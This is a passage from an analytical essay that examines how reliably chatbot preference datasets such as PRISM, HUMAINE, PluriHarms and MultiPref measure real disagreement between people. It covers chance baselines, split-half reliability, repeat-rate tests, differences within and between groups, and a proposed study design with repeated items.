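Chance alone produces some of this spread, because each score averages only a few choices. If someone picks at random among answers worth 0, 0.5 and 1, the standard deviation of one pick is √(1/6), or about 0.41. For an average of *n* picks it is

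$$\text{SD} = \frac{0.41}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Each participant saw about 14 prompts on the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. These were probably split almost evenly, since the AI judge's published accuracy rates are consistent with 94 test pairs on one dimension and 87 on the other. If the split was even, each participant made about seven picks per dimension, and with seven picks, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.15.

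But the main analysis drops every choice of the model's default answer, which leaves fewer than seven. If people chose the default as often on these prompts as on the rest, the baseline looks like this:

| Country | Chose the default | Choices left per dimension | SD from random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 61% | 2.7 | 0.25 |
| Italy | 53% | 3.3 | 0.23 |
| France | 51% | 3.4 | 0.22 |
| Brazil | 45% | 3.9 | 0.21 |
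| India | 35% | 4.6 | 0.19 |

The true baseline is slightly higher, because some people have fewer choices left than average. If every American had the same 61% chance of taking the default, about one in six would have at most one choice left on a given dimension.

On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.25 is large. If everyone made three random picks on each dimension, 55% of people would land away from the centre on both axes, about 14% in each quadrant, and the distribution would have a single peak in the middle. The survey found this same pattern, so the pattern alone can't establish that people have different values.

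People clicking at random would split evenly among the traditional, balanced and secular answers. The same split would appear if everyone read carefully and shared the same tastes, with each person choosing each answer a third of the time.

Split-half reliability can separate stable differences between people from chance. An analyst randomly divides each person's prompts into two halves, calculates a score from each half, with lower scores for more traditional answers, and correlates the two scores across people. If everyone has the same tastes, the correlation will be close to zero. If some people consistently choose traditional answers, they will score low in both halves, which makes the correlation positive.

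Suppose the observed standard deviation in the US were 0.30 and the chance baseline 0.25. The variance due to stable differences would be 0.30² − 0.25² = 0.0275, about 31% of the total, and people's underlying tastes would have a standard deviation of 0.17. Let *R* be the reliability of the full score, here 0.31. The expected correlation *r* between the halves follows from the Spearman-Brown formula:

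$$R = \frac{2r}{1 + r} \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{R}{2 - R} \approx 0.18$$

With around 3,000 people per country, a correlation of 0.18 would be easy to distinguish from zero. Zhang and colleagues don't report testing for such a correlation, though their existing data would be enough. Without that test, the survey shows that people choose different answers to the same prompt, but not how many people consistently choose traditional ones.

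### Differences in degree and in direction

*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026), a study of faces, art and jokes, gives some idea of what a reliability test might find. It shows that individual data can be noisy and still contain real differences. In one analysis, 1,682 people arranged faces on a screen by the impressions the faces gave. The split-half reliability of a person's own arrangements was only 0.31. But a model that combined some of a person's arrangements with what it had learned from everyone else predicted that person's remaining arrangements better than the population average did, with a correlation of 0.338 against 0.295.

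Higashi also shows that different kinds of disagreement can produce the same amount of it. People may value the same qualities to different degrees. They may want opposite things, as when most viewers prefer figurative paintings and some prefer abstract ones. Or they may react to individual items in ways that no shared quality predicts. The distinction would matter for chatbots. An answer that is both accurate and warm can please everyone if people differ only in how much they care about those qualities, but no single answer can please everyone if some people want religious language and others want to avoid it.

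To tell these cases apart, Higashi fitted increasingly flexible models and checked which best predicted new people's judgments. For faces, a model in which people differed only in degree was enough. For artworks, 28% of 553 raters leaned the opposite way from the population on the abstract-figurative axis, but far fewer did when other people judged the same works. Jokes had the weakest shared preferences of any dataset, yet allowing for opposite tastes barely improved the predictions. Low agreement is therefore poor evidence that a population has split into opposing camps.

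None of this work involved chatbots, and people may disagree about answers on abortion more as they do about paintings than as they do about faces. But the method recovered individual tastes from 10 to 20 judgements per person, and the average Community Alignment annotator judged about 17 preset prompts. Researchers could try the method on that dataset, provided the prompts have enough in common.

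### How rankings shift between groups

PRISM and HUMAINE can be used to compare how groups rank models, but not to measure agreement about a single answer. Kirk and colleagues ranked the models in PRISM with a method called Pairwise Rank Centrality, which can be pictured as a counter moving between models. At each step, an opponent is picked at random, and the counter tends to move there if people usually prefer that opponent to the current model. A model's score is the share of time the counter spends on it over many steps, so the models people like best score highest.

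Cohere's Command ranked first overall but fell four places in at least one region. Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places among participants in the US, Llama-7b dropped seven in Asia, and Mistral-7b gained seven in Africa. Topic mattered about as much as region. Claude 2 gained up to six places and Zephyr-7b lost up to five, depending on whether the conversations were unguided, about values or about controversies.

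To measure how much rankings vary by chance, the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random. The rankings varied too much between samples to clearly separate the top ten models. To see roughly why, suppose the 21 models' chances of winning an opening turn were evenly spaced from 5% to 45%, so that neighbours were two percentage points apart. A hundred people would supply about 535 conversations, and each model would appear in about 100 of them. The margin of error for each model's win rate would be about eight points, or four places in the ranking.

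A model's drop of seven places in Asia is meaningful only if its rank rarely shifts that far in random groups of the same size. Comparing 21 models across seven regions gives 147 results, so the largest shifts would look impressive even if region made no difference.

HUMAINE's groups are much larger, with around 2,000 comparisons each. Petrova and colleagues measured how many places a model's rank in one group differs from its overall rank, averaged over models and groups. Among 28 models, this average rank shift was 2.8 places for age, 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity.

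Their hierarchical model estimates how each group departs from the general ranking, using partial pooling to pull weakly supported departures towards zero. How strongly it pulls depends on a spread parameter τ, estimated separately for age, ethnicity and politics. The prior expectation for τ is about 1/12. A departure of that size would turn an even match between two AI models into roughly 52 to 48 among people who pick a winner. Because the prior favours small differences, random noise is less likely to appear as a group difference, which makes the result for age more convincing.

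Even so, ranks exaggerate small differences when scores are close, and Petrova and colleagues note that many of the lower-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable. A useful baseline would be the shift recalculated after shuffling participants' ages at random. If shuffled ages gave a shift of 1.2, for example, the results for politics and ethnicity would look like little more than noise, while the result for age would still hold.

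The model also has no term for the individual, so it predicts the same preferences for every white Democrat under 35 and treats the differences among them as chance. Most participants made only one comparison, so the model could hardly separate individual differences from chance. Petrova and colleagues therefore call age the main source of differences in preference only in comparison with ethnicity and politics. Age may still explain very little of how one person's preferences differ from another's.

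### Small gaps between groups, large ones within

Variance in choices can be divided between and within groups just as it can be divided between people and items. If a share *p* of the whole population prefers one answer, and $p_g$ of group *g*, which makes up a share $W_g$ of the population, then

$$p(1-p) = \sum_g W_g\, p_g(1-p_g) + \sum_g W_g\,(p_g - p)^2$$

where the first sum is the variance within groups and the second is the variance between them.

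Suppose 55% of older people and 45% of younger people prefer a religious reply to a secular one, and the two groups are the same size. The total variance in their choices is 0.25. Differences between the groups account for 0.05² = 0.0025 of this, or 1%, and the other 99% lies within the groups. Two people from the same age group agree 50.5% of the time, and two from different groups agree 49.5% of the time, so knowing someone's age barely helps predict their choice.

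Yet the religious reply wins among older people and loses among younger ones, so the two groups rank the replies in opposite order. A leaderboard would show this as complete disagreement between generations. HUMAINE's rank shifts can therefore occur alongside wide variation within each age group. Groups can also be far apart. If the shares were 80% and 20%, differences between the groups would account for 36% of the variance, and age would predict a good deal about which reply a person prefers.

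Some of the 99% in this example is chance rather than personal taste, because people might have made some choices differently on another day. Measuring how much would require repeating prompts or checking for consistent patterns across them. The same problem affects the finding by Zhang and colleagues that values vary widely within countries but little between them. Chance inflates the spread of individual scores because each is based on a handful of choices, but it almost disappears from a country's average, which is based on thousands of people. If chance gave individual scores a standard deviation of 0.25, it would give the average of 3,000 people a standard deviation of only about 0.005.

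Comparing the two spreads therefore makes countries look less important than they are. In the earlier example, where the observed standard deviation within the US was 0.30, the stable part was only 0.17. Correcting for this could shrink the contrast a lot, but the finding would probably survive, since the researchers saw strong similarities between the countries' distributions.

Other research also suggests that demographic labels capture little of personal taste. Higashi found that tastes inferred from people's judgements of faces and art did not reflect the demographic details they had reported. Group averages are still useful to a developer who has no other information, but they are a poor substitute for asking each user.

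Averages over a whole dataset can also hide differences between groups. Imai and colleagues trained a small Llama model on PRISM and on Community Alignment and measured its margin, meaning how much more probable it made the answers people preferred than the ones they rejected. Education groups with few annotators tended to have below-average margins. Small groups like these have little effect on an average that weights every comparison equally. For example, if a group supplying 90% of comparisons has a margin of 1.0 and one supplying 10% has a margin of 0.2, the overall average is 0.92, while the average of the two groups is 0.6. Small groups' margins are also less precise, so some of the low ones may be noise.

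### Choosing several models instead of one

If groups rank models differently, a single winner may serve some of them badly. *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing a mixture of models instead. A lottery gives each model a probability of answering, and it is maximal if no model beats it in more than half of comparisons on average. Finding one requires only pairwise votes, which don't have to fit a single ranking.

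Khalaf and colleagues use an invented example to show that such lotteries can be very sensitive to who votes. Voters compare three models and split 80% to 20% on each pair. Among English speakers, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, which creates a cycle.

A small change in the population can greatly change how often the maximal lottery picks each model. If English speakers have 51% of the weight, model 1 narrowly beats both rivals in the pooled votes, and the lottery always picks it. At 49%, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, and the lottery picks models 1 and 3 about 49.5% of the time each and model 2 about 1%.

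To avoid this, Khalaf and colleagues define a robust lottery, which maximises the lowest win rate across all groups and rivals. In the example, it picks model 1 two-thirds of the time and model 2 one-third, and wins at least 40% of comparisons in both groups. Always picking model 1 would win only 20% of comparisons with model 3 among Spanish speakers. The lottery includes model 2, even though model 1 beats it in both groups, because model 2 does better against model 3 among Spanish speakers.

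They then applied both methods to votes from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, divided into four groups by prompt language. The ordinary maximal lottery on the pooled votes selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust version spread its choices over four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. It had a substantially higher win rate in the group it served worst.

The pooled result did not show that another mixture would serve the worst-off group better, which is a practical reason to keep votes from different groups separate. The finding is weaker evidence that people want different things. A model may lose on Spanish prompts because its Spanish is clumsy, which English speakers who read Spanish would notice too. People who write in different languages may also ask for help with different tasks. To find out whether the groups' preferences conflict, researchers would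 need bilingual people from both groups to judge the same answers.

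## Whether people would give the same answer twice

Researchers can distinguish firm opinions from choices people might later reverse only by repeating the question. Survey researchers were doing this long before chatbots existed, and many of their respondents changed their answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that preference datasets have the same problem.

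### What survey researchers found

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on many policy issues, many people's answers barely predicted what they said when asked the same question later. He called these answers non-attitudes. People without an opinion may answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering them a "don't know" option can change a survey's results dramatically.

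Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people whether the government should cap electricity prices. Four hundred have a settled view, with 300 in favour and 100 against. The other 600 have never thought about it and in effect toss a coin, so 300 of them say yes. The poll then reports 60% support, although support among people with a view is 75%. If the pollster asks everyone again, the 400 with a view and half of the rest will repeat their answer, which gives a repeat rate of 70% even though only 40% of people have a view.

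In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference while answering. The political scientist John Zaller gave a related account, in which people hold many conflicting considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind. For example, a woman who has just read about chatbots manipulating voters might rate a neutral answer on abortion 85 out of 100, because neutrality seems responsible. A week later, after arguing with an evasive customer-service bot, she might find the same answer cowardly and rate it 50. Both ratings reflect something she cares about, so the change is not random. Wording can also change people's answers, as when they respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate.

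How people are asked also affects their answers. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described preference reversals, which often involve two bets. For example, the first bet might offer an 80% chance of $5 and the second a 10% chance of $40, so each is worth $4 on average. Many people choose the first but put a higher price on the second. Preference datasets could have a similar problem, because some record which answer people choose and others record the score they give each answer.

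Reversals can occur even when people have stable preferences. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, point out that people may make different amounts of error when choosing and when pricing. Suppose everyone prefers the safer bet, but they choose it 80% of the time and price it higher only 55% of the time, because naming a price is harder. Researchers would see a gap of 25 percentage points even though nobody's preference had changed.

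O'Donoghue and colleagues tested this idea on 747 experiments. In 70–80% of them, people seemed to favour the safer bet more when choosing than when pricing. Yet 80–90% of the experiments were compatible with stable preferences plus error. This test is weak because stable preferences plus error can produce a very wide range of results. They then used data that linked each person's choices to their valuations, and assumed that preferences and errors were normally distributed. This time they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data, though choosing made people more cautious in only about half of them.

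There is evidence that people's choices between gambles are unstable, but a difference between the results of two methods isn't enough to show instability. To find out whether people's scores for chatbot answers conflict with their choices between them, researchers would need the same people to both score the answers and choose between them.

### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' responses into four types and suggest a way to detect and handle each:

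| Type | What the annotator does | How to detect it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having a preference | Show the same item again later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forms a preference from whatever comes to mind | Show the same content in different words | Ask more carefully |
| Measurement artefact | Misunderstands the task or doesn't read the answer | Look for illogical scores, such as a high score for a broken answer | Fix the task or screen annotators |
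| Genuine preference | Expresses a real view, which may still be unsettled | Check that it passes the other tests | Use it for training |

They also suggest swapping the order of the answers and checking whether someone takes a consistent position on related items. None of these tests can detect people who understand a question differently but answer it consistently.

The tests also separate the types less neatly than the table suggests. The woman who scored the same neutral answer 85 and then 50 had constructed her preference both times, but the repeat test would label her ratings non-attitudes. Someone who answers at random will also fail the rewording test. Both tests detect instability but not its cause. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same pattern of scores.

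### How often PRISM's participants contradicted themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for near-identical items that the same person had scored and found 683 pairs. In 136 of them, or 19.9%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

If people placed the slider at random, about 72% of pairs would differ by at least 15 points. If everyone had a fixed opinion but their scores varied around it with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 29% would. The observed rate of 19.9% is therefore compatible with fairly stable opinions and an imprecise slider. Some of the differences may also reflect real preferences, because only 65 of the 136 pairs contained identical answers.

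Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of similar pairs. A pooled rate and a median can differ this much. Suppose one annotator has 1 inconsistent pair out of 20, and two others each have 1 out of 2. The pooled rate is 3 out of 24, or 12.5%, but the median annotator's rate is 50%.

This can't explain the PRISM figures, though. An earlier draft reported that only 26.55% of annotators had any inconsistent pair. If that figure describes the same 683 pairs, the median annotator had no inconsistent pairs among them. The 56.4% fits a much larger set in the paper's appendix, where 54.9% of 43,933 pairs with similar prompts differed by at least 15 points.

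The larger set has about 31 pairs per participant, although participants wrote only about 19 messages each. These pairs are more likely to come from PRISM's opening turn, in which up to four models answered the same message, than from participants retyping their own messages. Four answers make six pairs, so the opening turns contain roughly 42,000 pairs. If these make up most of the set, the 56.4% mainly measures how often people scored different models' answers differently, as Kirk and colleagues asked them to. It would then not be evidence that the typical annotator is inconsistent.

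### The 44 identical cases

Ghafouri and colleagues next narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. The scores in these pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. The researchers classified each case:

| Content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artefact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
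| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethics and politics | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 25 (57%) | 14 (32%) | 4 (9%) | 1 (2%) |

One annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100, which the researchers called a non-attitude. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54. They classified this as a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. A reply that merely repeated the user's message received 47 and 1, which they called a measurement artefact. The only genuine but unsettled preference came from someone who gave 63 and 85 to an answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person.

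The 57% is a share of cases selected for being inconsistent, so it isn't the rate of non-attitudes in PRISM. That rate depends on how many identical items people scored alike. The 25 non-attitudes would be 42% of the identical pairs if PRISM had 60 in total, and 6% if it had 400. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent responses.

Many of the 44 cases may be identical replies shown within a single turn rather than repeats over time. PRISM's later turns paired two answers from the same model, and short, formulaic answers could easily come out identical. In one case, a participant thanked the model for its advice, and the reply, which mentioned investing money, received scores of 100 and 50. The participant is unlikely to have typed the same sentence in two conversations and received the same reply both times. More likely, two copies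 of the reply appeared side by side, and the participant assumed that one had to score higher. Under Ghafouri and colleagues' own scheme, this would be a measurement artefact, but they classified it as a non-attitude.

The three scores for "Hello" may come from separate conversations, since people often open with a greeting. But the whole task took only about 70 minutes on average, and each greeting may have appeared next to different answers. The same greeting might seem much better beside a refusal than beside a warmer reply. Researchers could check this by looking up the conversation and turn for each score.

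The classification also relied on Ghafouri and colleagues' judgement. They coded each case on five dimensions, including the type of content and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. They considered such a preference implausible for greetings, which helps explain why they classified all 18 cases of generic content as non-attitudes. They present the link between content and classification as support for their scheme, but much of that link follows from how they coded the cases. Someone who dislikes false cheerfulness in a chatbot could have a real preference even about a greeting.

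Only four of the 44 cases concern ethics or politics, although about 61% of PRISM's conversations were meant to be about values or controversies. Models are more likely to produce identical answers to greetings than to questions about abortion, so a search for identical answers will mostly find small talk. The low count therefore doesn't show that people's views on ethics and politics are stable. The "Hello" example shows that some scores in PRISM are close to meaningless, but we can learn very little from it about how people judge answers on contested subjects.

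### The same request in different words

To test the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 Americans recruited through Prolific scored how harmful it would be for an AI to answer each of 150 requests. The scale ran from 0, for a question about the weather, to 100, for help with child trafficking. People judged requests rather than a model's answers, so PluriHarms isn't a preference dataset. Everyone scored all the requests in a random order, so two similar ones were about 50 positions apart on average.

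Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests, which gave 673 pairs of scores. In 240 of these pairs of scores (35.7%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points. But in four of the seven pairs of requests, the researchers considered one request more harmful than the other. For example, they expected people to give a higher score to a request for a more graphic story about cruelty to a cat. In 106 of the 240 cases, the request they considered more harmful did score more than 15 points higher. The researchers expected these differences from people with coherent views, so the 35.7% isn't a useful measure of inconsistency.

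The other three pairs are more informative, because Ghafouri and colleagues considered the two requests in each pair equivalent. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases, differed by 16 to 30 points in 12.5%, and differed by more than 30 in 16.7%. If everyone had a fixed opinion and their scores varied around it with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 29% of cases would differ by more than 15 points, which matches the results, but only 3% would differ by more than 30. So most people seem to have been fairly consistent, while a minority changed their scores a great deal.

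The results varied widely between the pairs:

| Subject of the two requests | Average scores | Differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6 and 6 | 5% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 48 and 49 | 22% |
| Overriding safety systems in a nuclear reactor | 80 and 65 | 24% |

The Goldman Sachs questions are obviously harmless, so the 5% is a rough estimate of how often people were careless. Carelessness at that rate can't explain the 22% and 24% for the technical requests.

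However, people may have seen real differences between the technical requests. One reactor request was for steps to override the boron controls while ignoring alarms. The other was for a plan to maximise power by changing boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown, which may sound more like ordinary engineering. The average score was 15 points lower for the second wording, so many people apparently read it as less sinister. One annotator gave the two reactor requests 100 and 0, which is hard to justify however they are read. For the app, the average scores were almost the same, so the large differences came from some people raising their scores and others lowering them.

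One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues say that independent checks would strengthen their results. They also ran a small survey in which two of the 15 participants (about 13%) gave inconsistent scores to reworded requests.

Li and colleagues provide some evidence that the scores in PluriHarms are not mostly noise. They gave GPT-4.1 a person's scores for 100 requests and had it predict that person's scores for the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 points when it received the group's average scores instead. Some of this improvement may come from learning whether a person tends to give high or low scores. But if people had scored the requests at random, their own scores would not have improved the predictions.

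### What filtering removes

If some annotators are unreliable, a developer could remove them. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this on PluriHarms, but they didn't identify unreliable annotators by having them score anything twice. They grouped the requests into themes such as privacy and self-harm and calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of a person's scores within a theme}}{\text{expected variance of the same number of her scores picked at random}}$$

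A ratio near 1 means that a person's scores vary as much within the theme as across random requests. The researchers treat a low ratio as a sign of valid preferences.

This measure can make careful annotators look inconsistent, because the requests in PluriHarms were chosen to range from harmless to dangerous. Suppose Ana scores five requests about privacy 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95, while Ben scores them 85, 90, 90, 90 and 95. The variance is about 1,460 for Ana and 12.5 for Ben. If random sets of five scores have a variance of 1,200 for both, Ana's ratio is 1.2 and Ben's is 0.01. Ben counts as far more consistent, although Ana may have read each request closely while Ben reacted to the subject.

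The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not symmetric noise, because less consistent annotators judged more permissively. But people like Ana could produce the same pattern if they are permissive because they distinguish between cases.

The researchers then simulated a developer who asks five people about each request and labels it harmful if most of them score it above 50. They report that removing inconsistent annotators flipped the label for 18.6% of requests. In the appendix, however, the label flipped for 17 requests when they used only the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. If the simulation covered all 150 requests, 17 is 11.3%. Only the total of 28, or 18.7%, comes close to the reported figure,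 but it also counts the flips from removing the more consistent annotators.

Some verdicts would flip even if a developer removed people at random. PluriHarms contains many borderline requests, where a small change in who votes can change the verdict. If 52 of 100 people consider a request harmful, a random 50 of the 100 will have a majority for the opposite verdict more than a quarter of the time. Comparing the filter with many random halves would show how much of the 11.3% is due to inconsistency.

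Filtering could remove opinions along with noise. Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and more educated people tended to score requests as less harmful, while people with more experience of online toxicity scored them as more harmful. Removing lenient annotators might therefore remove more people from some groups than others. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic traits, politics and psychological measures barely predicted inconsistency, so the filter probably wouldn't change the demographic mix much.

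The filter could still favor stricter annotators. Demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in Li and colleagues' data, so most differences in leniency lie within groups. A filter could remove lenient women and men, or lenient liberals and conservatives, in equal proportions. The remaining annotators would judge requests more strictly, but a developer who checked only their demographics would not notice. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering produces better reward models.

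### Whether statistics can solve the problem

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the objection that errors average out in large datasets. This is partly true of random answers. In the electricity poll, the 600 people without a view don't change which side wins, but they reduce the winning side's support from 75% to 60%, and asking more people of the same kind won't restore it. Averaging works less well when wording affects everyone in the same way. The average scores for the two reactor requests differed by 15 points even though about 90 people had scored both.

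Another objection is that richer statistical models could handle the errors, for example by estimating each annotator's reliability and each item's difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the four types of response need different treatment, because a non-attitude contains no information about values while a constructed preference contains some. They add that ordinary noise models handle errors that lean in one direction poorly. This is less convincing, since a model could include a term for each person's leniency. The lack of repeated judgements is a harder problem, because a model can replace them only with assumptions.

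Inattention is a simpler explanation for contradictory scores. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the contradictions depend on wording and content, and persist among people who pass attention checks and answer consistently on clear cases. The difference between the Goldman Sachs and technical pairs supports their response for PluriHarms. In PRISM, however, inattention remains a good explanation for many of the 44 cases, especially the high scores for answers that only repeated the user's message.

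Finally, repeating items costs money. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that a light version, which repeats 5% of the items, would add about 5% to the budget. In their example, five annotators each judge 2,000 items at $0.50 per judgement, which costs $5,000, and the repeats add $250.

### A design with repeated items

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the lightest design repeat 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a separate session. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person to estimate individual consistency reliably. Someone who judges 2,000 items would get 100 repeats at 5%, but the median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons and would get only three to five at 5–8%. In a dataset like this, light repetition can show how stable people's judgements are overall, but not which annotators are unreliable.

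A study of contested values could work as follows:

1. Four hundred people each judge 40 pairs of answers. Thirty-two pairs concern contested subjects, with each answer expressing a different value, such as a religious and a secular reply to a question about grief. The other eight are controls in which one answer is clearly better. People can also say that they have no preference.
2. Two weeks later, they judge 16 pairs. Eight are exact repeats of contested pairs, with the answers in the opposite order half of the time. Four are contested pairs with a reworded prompt, and four are repeated controls.
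3. After another two weeks, 100 of them judge the eight repeated pairs again.

The second session increases the number of judgements by 40%, which is expensive for a whole dataset but affordable for a sample of its annotators. Its 3,200 exact repeats are enough to estimate the overall repeat rate to within about two percentage points.

Suppose people split 60 to 40 on the contested pairs, so that two different people agree 52% of the time. If people repeat their own choices 90% of the time, stable differences between them account for about 79% of the variation in choices. If they repeat them only 58% of the time, stable differences account for about 13%, and most of the apparent disagreement would change if the same people were asked again on another day.

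The other items help explain any instability. If people choose the worse answer in only 3% of the controls, carelessness can't be the main reason for a low repeat rate on contested subjects. If they repeat 80% of their choices when the wording is the same but 70% when it changes, the new wording accounts for the ten-point drop. In the third session, someone who changed their mind from answer A to answer B should choose B again, while someone answering at random will return to A half the time.

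Researchers shouldn't use the eight repeats to exclude individuals. Someone who normally repeats 75% of her choices will repeat four or fewer out of eight about 11% of the time by chance. Releasing every judgement from every session would be better, because developers could then train one reward model on all the data and another on the stable choices, and test which better predicts what new people prefer.

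## Whether the disagreement is about values

Repeating a question can show that two people reliably disagree, but not what they disagree about. Someone who twice picks a secular reply about grief over a religious one may object to religious language, or she may prefer the secular reply because it is shorter. A setting for brief answers would satisfy her only if length was the reason.

### Pairs of answers that split people

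*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies the causes of disagreement about chatbot answers. The researchers, a different team from the one behind Community Alignment, believe it is the first such study of general preferences. Earlier studies of disagreement covered narrower tasks, such as judging toxicity.

The researchers used two datasets of mostly everyday requests. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and marked their preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated the helpfulness of the answers in about 12,000 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with the most disagreement, so the researchers themselves published the individual judgements.

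They called a pair divergent if people preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. This applied to 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. After drawing up a list of causes from 100 divergent pairs per dataset, three of the researchers labelled 50 more from each:

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Told to pretend to be a database server, one answer introduces itself and the other shows a command line | 20% | 22% |
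| Length | 356 or 53 words on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | One answer rejects physical punishment for pets and the other suggests "acceptable" kinds | 16% | 0% |
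| Ability | One answer says a garbled sum can't be solved and the other tries | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | A request for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | Two objections to a question about why Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
| Error | An answer about number theory names the wrong algorithm | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over one pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to more than 160%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. They attribute over 75% of disagreements at least partly to factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests.

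Some of these disagreements would be stable without being about values. An annotator who knows that the algorithm in the number theory answer finds prime numbers, which wasn't the task, will reject the answer every time, while one who doesn't know this may accept it every time. Telling the second annotator about the error would probably end the disagreement. Two people who read the database request differently might also agree completely once the user explained what she wanted.

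The percentages are rough. Nearly all are even numbers, which suggests that they come from the 50 labelled pairs. If so, the margin of error for the 38% is about 13 points. The researchers also inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the answers, without asking the annotators. When annotators split over a long answer and a short one, some may have found the two equally good and picked one arbitrarily, even if length seems the obvious explanation.

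The list has no category for moral, religious or political disagreement, partly because prompts on subjects like hot pot seldom involve people's deepest convictions. Safety was a cause of disagreement in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, but not in HelpSteer2. The researchers also used a reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real requests. In 42% of these, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, compared with 5% of divergent pairs in MultiPref. The share of disagreement due to any one cause therefore depends heavily on which prompts researchers examine.

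### What PRISM's regression explains

PRISM has far more prompts about contested subjects. Kirk and colleagues used 30,049 answers from its opening turns to test whether simple features of an answer predict its score from 1 to 100. Their linear regression estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant:

| Feature of the answer | Change in score |
|---|---|
| 100 more characters | +2.7 |
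| Ends with a question | +2.6 |
| Contains a list | +7.2 |
| Contains a line break | −10.8 |
| Contains a disclaimer, such as "As an AI language model" | −2.3 |
| Names the model or its maker | −3.6 |
| Contains a refusal | −9.0 |

The features overlap, so some of these numbers are misleading on their own. Text counted as a list only if its items were on separate lines, so every list also contains a line break. The combined effect of the two is −3.6, so lists scored lower than unbroken paragraphs of the same length. Similarly, "I don't hold personal opinions" counts as both a disclaimer and a refusal, so an answer containing it would lose about 11 points.

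The effects may also partly reflect which model wrote the answer, because the regression doesn't account for this. If a weak model often inserts stray line breaks, its poor answers will make line breaks look unpopular.

Kirk and colleagues add that when at least one model refused, participants chose a model that hadn't refused 73% of the time. This is weak evidence that people dislike refusals, because if one of four models refuses, a person choosing at random will pick one of the other three 75% of the time. The nine-point drop in scores is better evidence.

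Together, the seven features account for about 6% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.056). Values explain at most part of the rest. Scores also vary because some answers are more accurate or relevant than others, some people score everything higher, and people place the slider imprecisely.

These other influences can be large. In PRISM, eight people typed "hello" and received the same reply, "Hello! How can I assist you today?", but their scores for it ranged from 21 to 100. Because the replies were identical, their features can't predict any of this spread, and it is hard to see how conflicting values could explain it either.

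Even on a religious question, a score can be ambiguous. Three people who asked a model whether God exists scored its one-word answer, "yes", at 71, 17 and 17. Either 17 could have come from an atheist who thought the answer was false or a believer who wanted more than one word.

The unexplained 94% can also include disagreement about style. The regression estimates a single effect of length for everyone, so opposite tastes cancel out. If half the participants scored long answers 80 and short ones 40, and the other half did the reverse, long and short answers would both average 60. Length would then explain none of the variation, even though it is the only thing participants disagree about. This is a serious limitation if length divides people as often as *Diverging Preferences* suggests.

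Estimating a separate effect of length for each participant would help. Kirk and colleagues recommend that future analyses account for the participant, the model and the conversation, and try to separate style from content. But each participant has at most about 23 opening answers, so the individual estimates would be imprecise.

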